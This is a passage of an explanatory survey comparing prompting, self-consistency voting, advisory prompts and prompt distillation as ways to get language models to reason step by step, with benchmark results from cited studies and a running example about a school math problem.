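# Getting language models to reason step by step: prompting, distillation and finetuning compared

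## What step-by-step reasoning is in a language model, and how it can be brought about

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Step-by-step reasoning in such a model is the intermediate working it writes between a question and its final answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. A user can ask for steps in the prompt, which is the text the model receives. A developer can fix how the response begins, or train the model to write traces without being asked. These methods differ in cost and in how well they carry over to new problems. Researchers disagree about whether training teaches a model to reason or makes it use a kind of reasoning it could already produce more often. The second effect is called elicitation.

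### One token at a time

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it to the sequence, and the network runs again on the longer sequence. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe chain of thought as feeding the intermediate tokens back into the network as part of its input. A model writes out a calculation by the same process it uses to continue a news article, and the figures it has already written are available to every later pass.

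*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) shows two responses to the same math problem from Olmo-3-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. The problem says that 834 students, two-thirds of a school, study music, and asks how many students the school has. One third is 417, so the answer is 1,251. One response is five tokens long and gives the wrong answer, 1,002. The other uses 335 tokens to restate the problem, note that the music students are two-thirds of the total, and work from there to the correct answer.

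Wang and colleagues used the same weights both times and fixed only the first two tokens of each response, so that one began with a line break and "Answer" and the other with a blank line and "Okay". Their prompts for this model already asked for a step-by-step solution, but after "Answer" the number comes next, which leaves almost no room to work it out.

### A sum over traces

The probability that a model reaches a given answer by way of a trace is

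p(a | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

where x is the question, r a trace and a the answer. Each possible trace contributes the chance that the model writes it, multiplied by the chance that the answer follows once it is there. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, build a training method on this sum, and they note that it differs from the probability of giving the same answer with no trace at all. Nobody can add up every possible trace, so in practice researchers sample some. The sum is useful, according to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), when the jump from question to answer is harder to model than the two smaller jumps through the trace.

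In the formula, accuracy can rise in two ways. The model can write sound traces more often, or it can answer correctly more often after writing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes a sound trace for the school problem 30% of the time and then answers correctly in 90% of those cases, while an unsound trace leads to the right answer 10% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.27 + 0.07, or 34%. Doubling the share of sound traces raises accuracy to 58%, while making sound traces always lead to the right answer raises it only to 37%. With other numbers the second change would help more, but a model that can do the sums and seldom writes them out has most to gain from the first.

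Olmo-3-7B looks like such a model. Wang and colleagues apply the same factoring to the response opening, its first few tokens, and separate the probability of an opening from the probability of what comes after it. They sampled 2,000 responses to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, without fixing the openings. Responses that began with a blank line were right 72% of the time, compared with 25% for those that began with a single line break. On the 340 problems that drew both kinds of opening, responses with the blank line were still right 47 percentage points more often than the rest, so the gap probably isn't just a result of easier problems attracting better openings.

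### Why writing the steps down adds computation

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, has a fixed number of layers. Each layer can build on the results of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many operations can depend on one another within a single pass. The school problem needs only two such operations, halving 834 and then tripling the result, and a large network can probably do both in one pass. It probably can't do the same for a calculation with hundreds of dependent steps.

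*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how intermediate steps extend what transformers with constant depth and constant numerical precision can compute. Without these steps, such a transformer can compute only what a fixed-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can, however long the input grows. If its size grows only polynomially, a circuit like this cannot tell whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. With T intermediate steps, the transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. In the proof, the model evaluates one gate per step and writes down the result, which the next pass reads as input. Each step can therefore use the network's full depth. To solve the string problem, the model only needs to write, after each digit, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.

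Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to compose long sequences of permutations of five elements. Without a trace, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing. Because a trace gives the model more labels to learn from as well as more computation, they trained another set of networks to output the same intermediate results without feeding them back in as input. Only the networks with traces could solve the task well, which is good evidence that the benefit comes from feeding the steps back in.

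The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating such results to real trained models a central challenge for the field. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, the constant-precision network is no more powerful than it is with no steps. The extra computation also does not have to take the form of words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) covers networks that gain serial steps by looping over their own internal states.

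Before the theorem, *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) proposed letting a model write its steps on a "scratchpad" before it answers, and tested this with both prompting and training. On evaluating polynomials, a model with 137 billion parameters, prompted with four examples, got 8.8% right when the examples left out the steps and 20.1% when they included them. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the task, improved from 31.8% to 50.7% with the steps. The steps helped under both methods, but the models differ too much in size for these figures to show which method works better. The steps lowered accuracy when models were trained on only 374 human-written programming tasks and asked to predict what programs would output. The version that wrote out each step got 5% right, while the version that answered directly got 10%. Writing out the steps gives a model more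 text to get right, and a model trained on too few examples of the format can do worse than if it answered directly.

### Kinds of model, and the quantities that training changes

A base model has learned only to predict text, mostly from very large collections of documents. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on pairs of requests and good responses. A thinking model has learned to write a long trace before it answers, and the user can often switch this off. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant recipe for thinking models as supervised finetuning followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own attempts when their final answers pass an automatic check. On MATH-500, Wang and colleagues measured scores of 42% for the base version of Olmo-3-7B, 92% for the instruction-tuned version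 and 96.5% for the thinking version. The base model had a different prompt format from the other two, so training may not account for the whole gap.

Supervised finetuning raises the probability of a given target response, token by token. For a target of m tokens y₁ … y_m, it minimises the loss

L(θ) = −(1/m) Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

where θ stands for the model's weights. A target token to which the model already gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so training pushes hardest on tokens the model did not expect. Note that the loss knows only the response it has. If the target solution to the school problem goes through 417, a model that would rather multiply 834 by 3/2 gets no credit for a perfectly good method.

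Distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher, can use more information than one target text. It can compare the two models' whole probability distributions over the next token. The usual measure is the KL divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_v P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

The sum runs over tokens v, weighted by the distribution named first. Forward KL puts the teacher first and penalizes the student for neglecting things the teacher does, while reverse KL puts the student first and penalizes it for doing things the teacher rarely does. Suppose the teacher uses the two methods for the school problem equally often and the student uses the first 99% of the time. The forward divergence is 1.61 and the reverse only 0.64, because the student has almost dropped one method but hasn't added any that the teacher doesn't use. The labels depend on which model an author treats as the reference. Wang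 and colleagues, for instance, compare a trained model with its base and call the direction "forward" when the trained model comes first.

Accuracy needs a definition as well, because sampling makes a model's responses vary. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled response is correct, and pass@k the chance that at least one of k is. The standard estimate comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Sample n responses to a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

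pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k picks from the pool are all wrong. With four responses, one of them right, pass@2 is one half. The estimate assumes that the samples are independent and that n is reasonably large next to k, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out.

Much of the dispute over whether training teaches reasoning or elicits it concerns the gap between a model's accuracy on one try and its accuracy over many. The base version of Olmo-3-7B solves 42% of MATH-500 problems on a single try (pass@1) and 94% within 16 tries (pass@16). Elicitation is therefore a serious explanation for later gains on this test. The gap does not settle the dispute, because a model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, and any new ability would be easier to see on problems that the base model fails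 however often it tries.

### The routes, by what they change

| Route | What changes | On the school problem |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input | Put an instruction to think step by step, or a few solved problems, before the question |
| Fixed opening | The first tokens of the response | Start the response with "Okay" and let the model continue |
| Prompt distillation | The weights | Train the model without the instruction to match its behaviour with it |
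| Self-distillation | The weights | Train the model to match a copy of itself that has the worked solution in its prompt |
| Supervised finetuning | The weights | Train on a solution that a person or a stronger model wrote |
| Reinforcement learning | The weights | Sample many attempts and make those that end in 1,251 more likely |

In terms of the formula, prompting replaces x with a longer input. Fixing the opening of the trace restricts the sum to traces that start that way, which can be surprisingly effective. Two tokens raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. Training can change both factors at once, for every question, and its effect lasts, whereas a prompt helps only while it is in the input. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) therefore set out to move the benefit of a prompt into the weights.

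### Four criteria

Controllability is how closely the trace follows the user's instructions at the time of use. An evaluator can measure this by requesting a trace on some questions and no trace on others, then counting how often the model complies. Control over length can be measured by comparing the number of tokens requested with the number written, and control over content by asking for a particular method and checking whether the trace uses it.

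Answering N questions by a given route costs C_train + N·c, where C_train is the one-time cost of data and training, and c is the cost of the tokens that the model reads and writes for each question. If a trained model costs less per question than a long prompt, the savings cover C_train after C_train / (c_prompt − c_trained) questions. Traces make up a large part of c; the correct response to the school problem, for example, was 67 times as long as the wrong one.

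Reliability is measured separately for answers and traces. For answers, the measures are pass@1 and how much pass@1 changes when only the wording of the prompt changes. The change can be large. Wang and colleagues tested a version of Olmo-3-32B after reinforcement learning and found that it scored 90% on MATH-500 with the prompt used in training, and 54% with another prompt that also asked for steps. For traces, the measure is faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reports what determined the answer. One test adds a misleading hint to the question, such as a remark that a teacher got 1,002. The tester then counts how many traces mention the hint, among the responses whose answer it changed.

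Generalisation is a model's accuracy on problems unlike those that shaped its prompt or training data, compared with its accuracy on familiar ones. The unfamiliar problems can be harder versions of the same task. Nye and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved steadily with model size. The unfamiliar problems can also come from a different task. Wang and colleagues chose their openings on mathematics problems and then tested them on writing code. The opening for the base model Olmo-3-7B raised coding accuracy from 50% to 70%, but the one for Qwen3-14B, another base model, lowered it from 86% to 83%.

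## Asking for steps in the prompt

Prompting is easier to set up than distillation or finetuning. A user can give worked examples or an instruction to think step by step, and can also sample many traces and keep the most common answer. Researchers published all three methods between January and May 2022. Later work has tested how much they help outside mathematics, and how much they still help models that write out steps without being asked.

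### Worked examples

A few-shot prompt puts several solved examples before the question. Usually each example gives only a question and its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the working in between. With one example instead of their eight, such a prompt for the school problem could read:

> Q: A farm has 12 goats, which make up a quarter of its animals. How many animals does it have? A: A quarter of the animals is 12, so the farm has 4 × 12 = 48 animals. The answer is 48. Q: At one school, 834 students study music, which is two-thirds of all its students. How many students does it have? A:

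The model continues from the last "A:". Because the example reaches its answer step by step, the model is more likely to do the same. Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five arithmetic datasets. Their main benchmark was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that some of their models solved.

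| Model and parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The previous best score, 55%, came from a GPT-3 model finetuned on the task and a second model trained to judge its solutions. PaLM beat that score with eight examples in the prompt and no further training. But the gain depended on the problems being hard enough. On problems that need a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with either prompt.

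The small models did not gain on GSM8K. They wrote fluent traces that made no sense, and often did not reach a final answer. A trace helps only if the model can carry out most of its steps, and these models struggled even with simple arithmetic. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method starts to help at around 100 billion parameters, although the 62-billion-parameter PaLM had already tripled its score. That threshold describes the models of 2022 and is not a general limit, as the much smaller Olmo-3-7B shows.

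The largest LaMDA scored 6.5% on GSM8K without written working and 14.3% with it. Wei and colleagues used this model to test three simpler explanations for the improvement.

- **The model only needs to write down the equation.** They cut the working in the examples to a bare equation, which for the school problem would be 834 ÷ 2 × 3 = 1,251. The score was 5.4%, so on these problems the equation alone was not enough. On MAWPS, a collection of mostly easier problems, equations raised accuracy from 43.2% to 50.1%, about half of what full working achieved.
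- **The model only needs more tokens, and so more computation, before it answers.** They replaced the working with a row of dots as long as the equation. The score was 6.4%. Dots give the network extra passes, but they don't record a partial result that a later pass could read. The test does not rule out that a model could learn to use dots with training.
- **The working only reminds the model of relevant knowledge.** They moved the working in each example to after the answer. The prompt then held the same information, but the model had to answer before writing any steps. The score was 6.1%.

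These results fit the theory that a trace helps by carrying intermediate results forward. But they come mainly from one weak model, and an eight-point difference on a test where it failed more than 85% of the time is limited evidence for a general theory.

The choice of examples matters less for arithmetic than for some other tasks. When two other members of the team wrote the working for the same eight questions, LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6%, and a terser version gave 11.1%. All three scores were higher than the score from a prompt without working. Another task describes people who flip or don't flip a coin and asks whether it is still heads up. LaMDA's accuracy on it was 99.6% with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's. In early trials on reversing a list of five items, two co-authors could not write a prompt that worked, and a third wrote one that gave perfect accuracy.

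Examples that showed the steps also helped on inputs longer than any in the prompt. Given such examples for joining the last letters of two-word names, the largest PaLM model got 63% of four-word names right. With examples that gave only answers, it failed on the longer names.

### One sentence in place of examples

Worked examples leave it unclear whether the prompt teaches a method or brings out one that the model already has. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples altogether. Their method is called zero-shot because the prompt contains no solved problems, and it runs the model twice. For the school problem, the first prompt is:

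> Q: At one school, 834 students study music, which is two-thirds of all its students. How many students does it have? A: Let's think step by step.

The model continues the first prompt with a reasoning trace. The second prompt repeats the first prompt and the trace, then adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" so that the model fills in a number. "Let's think step by step" comes after the "A:", so it serves as the start of the model's own answer and is an early example of a fixed response opening.

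Kojima and colleagues mainly used text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised its accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight examples that gave only the answers raised it to just 33.8% and 15.6%. Eight examples that also showed the reasoning raised it to 93.0% and 48.7%, but they had to suit the task. When the examples came from a multiple-choice test of common sense, accuracy on MultiArith was only 27.0%.

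Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think step by step" did best, and the word "First" followed by a comma came close at 77.3%. "Let's think" alone scored 57.5%. Phrases that discouraged thinking or were irrelevant to the problem left accuracy near or below the baseline. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%.

This is good evidence for elicitation. "First," cannot teach a model arithmetic, as eight solved problems could in principle, so the ability to solve most of MultiArith must already have been in the weights, and the ordinary prompt failed to bring it out. The ability may have come from worked solutions in the training data of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had not published. Instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the largest PaLM, which was not instruction-tuned, also improved on GSM8K, from 12.5%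 to 43.0%. The result is not evidence about problems that a model fails under every prompt.

Some of the other reported gains are less solid because they depend on which prompt was used to get an answer from the model when it wrote no steps. On the coin-flip task, text-davinci-002 scored 12.8% without steps under one answer prompt and 53.8% under another, so the sentence asking for steps added 79 points or 34. The arithmetic results barely changed between the two answer prompts.

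On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, adding the sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model places the car in a child's room, adds that a child's room is in a house, and chooses "house". The reasoning is sensible enough, but it continues after reaching the expected answer, the child's room. Kojima and colleagues saw the same problem in arithmetic, where the model sometimes reached the right number and then changed it with further steps.

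### Taking a vote

A single trace can go wrong at any step. Self-consistency, the third method, reduces this risk by sampling many traces. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, kept the prompt with worked examples as it was. For the school problem, they would send the text about goats and music students 40 times, sample a trace each time, discard the traces and count the answers. The method returns

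â = argmax_a Σ_i 1[a_i = a]

where a_i is the answer of the i-th response and the bracket counts 1 when that answer equals a. An answer's share of the votes estimates the sum over traces from the previous section, and the method picks the answer with the largest share.

The vote can be right even when most of the traces are wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 18 of the 40 traces end in the correct answer, 1,251, while 12 end in 1,002 and the other 10 are spread across different answers. A single response has a 45% chance of being right, but the vote returns 1,251. If the first two counts were swapped, the vote would return 1,002, and sampling more traces would make that error more likely. The method relies on sound traces reaching the same answer more often than unsound ones do.

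On arithmetic, sampling several reasoning traces and voting on the answer usually beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so produces one trace. Voting over 40 traces raised the largest PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, and LaMDA from 17.1% to 27.7%. It also worked when the prompt had no examples, only "Let's think step by step", raising PaLM from 43.0% to 69.2%. To check that the benefit did not come from voting alone, Wang, Wei and colleagues shuffled the order of the examples 40 times, took one greedy trace from each version and let those vote. LaMDA reached only 19.2% this way, so the variety that sampling adds to the traces matters.

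Weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability of its trace made almost no difference, because the model gave sound and unsound traces similar probabilities. The size of the majority was more informative, since answers with larger majorities were more likely to be right. A split vote can therefore serve as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

Voting over sampled answers requires the model to write many traces, although five or ten bring most of the gain. It also requires answers that can match exactly, so counting votes is simple for numbers and multiple-choice letters but much harder for essays.

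### Where the steps help

The first experiments relied heavily on arithmetic. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined whether asking for steps helps more widely. They found 110 papers from three 2024 conferences that compared prompts for steps with prompts for direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in all. On average, steps added 14.2 points on symbol-manipulation tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

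Published papers may favour tasks on which a method works, so Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves, and found the same pattern. Asking for steps raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, but made little or no difference on most tests of common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. One exception was StrategyQA, on which 10 of the 14 models improved significantly. Its questions require combining several facts, and its designers built it to reward breaking a question into parts.

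The clearest result comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Up to 95% of the total gain from steps came from questions where either the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. An equals sign is a rough marker of mathematics, since asking for steps makes one more likely to appear in the response. Still, for questions with no equals sign in either, Sprague and colleagues found no feature that predicted when steps would help.

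Sprague and colleagues then tested whether steps help more with planning the solution to a word problem or with carrying it out. For the school problem, the plan could be a line of Python that divides 834 by two-thirds, and carrying it out means getting 1,251. They had models write such plans and then either answer at once, work through the plan in steps, or pass it to a program that executes it. In many cases, answering at once from the plan brought only a small part of the gain from reasoning in steps. Working through the plan in steps brought much more, and executing it with the program did better still in most settings.

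So steps mainly help a model keep track of a calculation, and a calculator or logic solver, where available, tends to do this better. This seems to conflict with the equation-only test by Wei and colleagues, in which LaMDA struggled to find the right equation at all. Both results can be true, because the models of 2024 were much better at translating a problem into formal terms, which left execution as the weak point. A Python plan with several lines is also a form of step-by-step working, unlike a single equation.

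Sprague and colleagues studied only prompting. They suggested that models finetuned more heavily for reasoning might benefit on a wider range of tasks, so their results are not an upper bound on how much thinking models benefit from reasoning step by step.

### Tasks on which steps lower accuracy

Psychologists have long known that people do worse on some tasks when they think aloud. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) tested models on six such tasks to see where reasoning step by step would hurt them too. When the models were asked for steps, their accuracy fell sharply on three tasks, and results on the other three were mixed.

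The first of the three tasks is learning an artificial grammar, which means judging from examples whether strings of letters follow hidden rules. The second is recognising a face among others that fit much the same description. The third is learning labels for a set of items when the pattern has exceptions. In all three tasks, the useful information is hard to put into words. A verbal description of a face leaves out most of what distinguishes it from similar faces, and a simple rule for the labels gets the exceptions wrong. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents the results on these tasks as a reason to use cognitive science to find weak points in models.

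*Mind Your Step (by Step)* reports its largest drop, 36.3 percentage points, from GPT-4o, an ordinary model, to OpenAI's o1-preview, an early thinking model. The two models differ in more than their reasoning traces, so this figure is weaker evidence about the effect of steps than a comparison of two prompts on one model would be.

*The Curse of CoT* (2025) suggests why reasoning step by step can make answers worse when the model has to infer a pattern from examples in the prompt. On this account, the final answer depends both on the pattern that the model states and applies in its trace and on a pattern that it picks up from the examples without stating it, as it would when answering directly. The models were poor at stating the pattern, yet their final answers were right more often than the stated patterns would suggest, so the unstated process must have made up for some of the errors.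 A bad trace would therefore add noise to an answer that would have been better without it.

Thinking models also have this problem. Hu and colleagues report that accuracy often rises with the length of the trace and then falls, and that on trivial problems these models can write tens or hundreds of times more text than ordinary models for very little gain. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested them on questions about what other people believe or intend, and found that wrong answers tended to have longer traces. Length probably causes some of the failures, since limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced them, though harder questions may also lead to longer traces. The models also tended to start from the answer options and look for a justification. Making them reason first and compare with the options afterwards helped.

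The kind of question seems to matter more than the broad subject. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped with questions about social intent, where the literal reading is misleading and further thought corrects it. It made answers worse on some trick questions about wording and some questions about everyday physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right but changed after more thinking.

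### What the instruction adds now

In 2022, asking for steps could quadruple a model's score. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this effect remained in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each question 25 times under each prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly without explanation, and another said "Think step by step."

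Asking for steps generally raised average accuracy across five ordinary models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most, 13.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 gained 11.7. GPT-4o-mini's gain of 4.4 points was not statistically significant. Responses took 35% to 600% longer.

Meincke and colleagues also used a stricter measure, the share of questions that a model got right in all 25 trials. On this measure, Sonnet 3.5 improved by 10.1 points, GPT-4o did not change significantly, and the other three models got worse, with Gemini Pro 1.5 falling 17.2 points. Even rare mistakes lower this score considerably. A model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time has a 78% chance of getting it right in all 25 trials, and at 97% the chance falls to 47%. A prompt can therefore raise the average by helping on hard questions, yet make the model less reliable on questions it had nearly always got right.

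Even the average gains overstate what a user gets by adding the instruction, because they were measured against a baseline in which models were told not to explain their answers. Without that restriction, many of these models wrote out some steps anyway, and Meincke and colleagues found that asking them to do so had little impact. Much of the measured gain is better described as the performance a model loses when it is told not to reason.

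Thinking models had little left to gain from the instruction. It raised o3-mini's score by 2.9 points and o4-mini's by 3.1, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3. The share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right in all 25 trials also fell by 13.1 points. Responses took 20% to 80% longer.

These results come from one benchmark of science questions and may not hold for other tasks, and all eight models are now at least a year and a half old. But the direction of the results makes sense if the instruction works by eliciting steps the model wouldn't otherwise write. It would then add nothing once training has made a model write steps by default.

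### Turning traces into written advice

A prompt can give more specific help than a request for steps. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) tried to condense what a model gains from its thinking mode into short written advice, and then to use that advice with thinking switched off. They call this prompt distillation, but unlike the training method of the same name, it doesn't change the model's weights.

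The procedure first runs a small model on a set of problems twice, once with thinking and once without. For each problem where the two results differ, a larger model (GPT-5.4-mini) reads both responses, the trace and the correct answer, then explains why thinking helped or hurt and suggests advice. GPT-5.4 condenses the suggestions into instructions about what to do and what to avoid, and writes three candidate prompts. The candidate that scores best on a separate set of problems gets a final test on problems not used to develop it.

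One of the tasks was to predict whether a Python function would raise an error. In one example, the function compared an empty string with the number zero, which Python does not allow. With thinking mode off, the model predicted no error. It answered correctly when given advice, drawn from a trace of a similar problem, to check the types of values at each operation. This took 246 tokens, compared with 312 in thinking mode.

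Faisal and colleagues tested four small models, two Qwen3 and two Gemma 4, on four programming tasks. With thinking off, the advice raised accuracy in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, by 3.5 points on average. Ten of the gains were statistically significant. The largest gain was on error prediction, where Qwen3-4B went from 44.7% to 56.2%. The models wrote 56.3% fewer tokens with the advice than with full thinking. The Gemma models were 1.3 points less accurate on average than with full thinking, but the Qwen models were 16.8 points less accurate, so the advice gave them only a small part of the benefit of thinking.

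A fairer comparison limits thinking to roughly the number of tokens the model writes when given the advice. Faisal and colleagues made this comparison for three models on two tasks. In five of the six cases, the model was more accurate with the advice than with limited thinking, and it used fewer tokens.

It is less certain how the advice works. Responses with the advice were usually longer than ordinary responses without thinking, which suggests that the models briefly worked through the problem in the answer itself. Part of the gain may therefore come from the known benefit of writing out steps, and comparing the advice with a bare "think step by step" would help to show how much. The content of the traces does seem to matter. When the larger model saw only the final responses, the resulting advice was 2.9 points worse on average, although the difference was significant in only 5 of 16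 cases. An automatic prompt-optimisation method that also had access to the traces did about as well overall.

The advice only partly carries over to other models. Models gained 3.5 points on average from advice based on their own responses and 1.3 from advice based on another model's. Advice based on another model's responses helped with predicting errors and writing code, but on average it slightly lowered accuracy at predicting a program's inputs or outputs.

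The quality of the model giving the advice mattered even more. When Faisal and colleagues replaced the GPT models with small ones like those being tested, average accuracy fell by 4.5 to 6.6 points on error prediction and by 3.8 to 11.4 on input prediction. The original gains on these tasks had averaged 6.0 and 3.5 points, so the replacement removed most or all of the benefit. The small models could evidently follow good advice but not extract it from their own traces. The prompt may therefore supply some of the larger model's understanding of programming, which would make this a less pure case of elicitation than "Let's think step by step".

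## Prompt distillation: training a model to act as if the prompt were there

Written advice, like any other prompt, helps a model only while it is in the input. Prompt distillation trains the model to respond as if it had read the prompt, so users can send only the question. Many researchers call the method context distillation. A few, including Faisal and colleagues, use the term "prompt distillation" to mean writing better prompts.

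### The basic algorithm

Thinking Machines' *Prompt Distillation*, a guide from an AI company that offers finetuning tools, describes two stages. First, a teacher model responds to many questions, with the prompt included each time. The developer then deletes the prompt and finetunes a student model on the pairs of questions and responses. The teacher and student can start as the same model. The student trains with the usual supervised finetuning loss, so the method differs from ordinary finetuning only in where the target responses come from.

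For the school problem, the prompt could be the instruction to think step by step. The teacher might respond that one third of the school is 417 students, so the whole school has 1,251. The training pair contains the problem without the instruction, and this response. After training on enough such pairs, the student should write out steps without being given the instruction. This method doesn't require known correct answers, because the target is whatever the prompted teacher wrote, right or wrong.

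A distilled model is tied to one prompt. As *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out, each new context needs its own training run, which is too slow for interactive use. The method therefore suits prompts that a developer would otherwise send unchanged many times.

### From a helpful assistant to a scratchpad

Prompt distillation began as a way to save space. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen sample conversations to make base models act as helpful assistants. The prompt took up most of the 8,192 tokens the models could read at once.

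They could have finetuned the models on the prompt itself, but this has a different effect. A model that reads the numbers from 1 to 63 expects 64 next. A model finetuned on the same list doesn't expect a new text to begin with 64, although it quickly picks up the pattern once someone starts counting. Finetuning on a prompt makes texts like the prompt more likely, whereas reading a prompt changes what the model expects to follow it. To get the second effect without the prompt, Askell and colleagues minimised

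L(θ) = D( p₀(X | c) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where c is the prompt, X a text, p₀ the original model and p_θ the student. This is a forward KL divergence, since the prompted teacher comes first.

Askell and colleagues put the prompt in front of existing texts, so their teacher did not write any responses. Half of the texts were ordinary training data and half were questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange. At each position they recorded the teacher's 50 most probable next tokens and their probabilities, then trained the student to match those probabilities without the prompt. The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of their tests, though not all. People who talked to both preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence of a small loss. The aim was a helpful manner, so we can learn little about reasoning from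 these results.

Snell and colleagues turned the idea into a more general training method, in which the teacher writes responses to practice questions. The developer also supplies a function f that picks out the part of each response the student should learn. The loss is

L(θ) = −E log p_θ( f(y) | s(x) )

where x is a practice question, y the teacher's response to the full prompt, and s(x) the shorter prompt that the student sees. If f keeps the whole response, the student learns to write the steps. If f keeps only the final answer, the student has to learn to manage without them.

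They tested the second option on adding numbers of up to eight digits. The teacher was T5-small, a small language model finetuned on 500 sums with the working written out on a scratchpad. It got 93% of sums right when it used the scratchpad. The student was trained only on the sums and the teacher's final answers. Its accuracy at answering directly rose from 0% to 94.7%, and it used an eighth as many tokens as the teacher. With the same amount of training data, training on scratchpads first and direct answers afterwards gave 72%, and training on both together gave 61%.

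The student could not do these sums directly before training, so distillation seems to have added an ability rather than just brought out an existing one. But addition suits distillation unusually well, because a program can generate endless practice sums and the teacher gets nearly all of them right. The same approach did less for a model with 11 billion parameters, whose direct accuracy on eight-digit sums rose from 1% to 17%. The training also raised this model's accuracy on simple word problems about adding two quantities from 17% to 30%.

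Another of their experiments, on translating English questions into database queries, compared distilling a prompt with finetuning on the examples inside it. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the teacher got 28.2% right. A model finetuned on those eight examples got 18.9%, and a student distilled from the prompted teacher got 27.9%. The student probably did better than the finetuned model because the teacher could apply the examples to many new questions, giving the student far more than eight targets to learn from.

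### Keeping the steps or dropping them

The choice of f makes a great difference to what the network has to do. If the student keeps the steps, training only has to make sound traces as likely without the prompt as they were with it. The student can still write down 417 and read it back. If the steps go too, the student must match in one jump the answers that the teacher reached through its traces:

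p_θ(a | x) ≈ Σ_r p(r | c, x) · p(a | c, x, r)

The student has only the few tokens of the answer in which to do what the teacher spread over a whole trace.

Training a model to reason step by step without the prompt appears to be fairly easy. In *Prompt Baking*, Bhargava and Witkowski (2024) distilled prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning and reported better accuracy without the prompt on six benchmarks, including GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. Across their experiments, which also covered personas and news headlines, training often took as little as five minutes. Stopping it early gave a model that behaved as if the prompt had only part of its effect. The short training time is consistent with the view that such training makes the model use reasoning it could already produce.

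Dropping the steps works only for some tasks. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu et al., 2024) tested it on Llama-2-70B-chat, an instruction-tuned model. The paper borrows its terms from psychology, where System 1 is quick, automatic thought and System 2 is slow, deliberate thought. In the paper, System 1 means that a language model answers directly, and System 2 means any method where it writes intermediate text before its final response.

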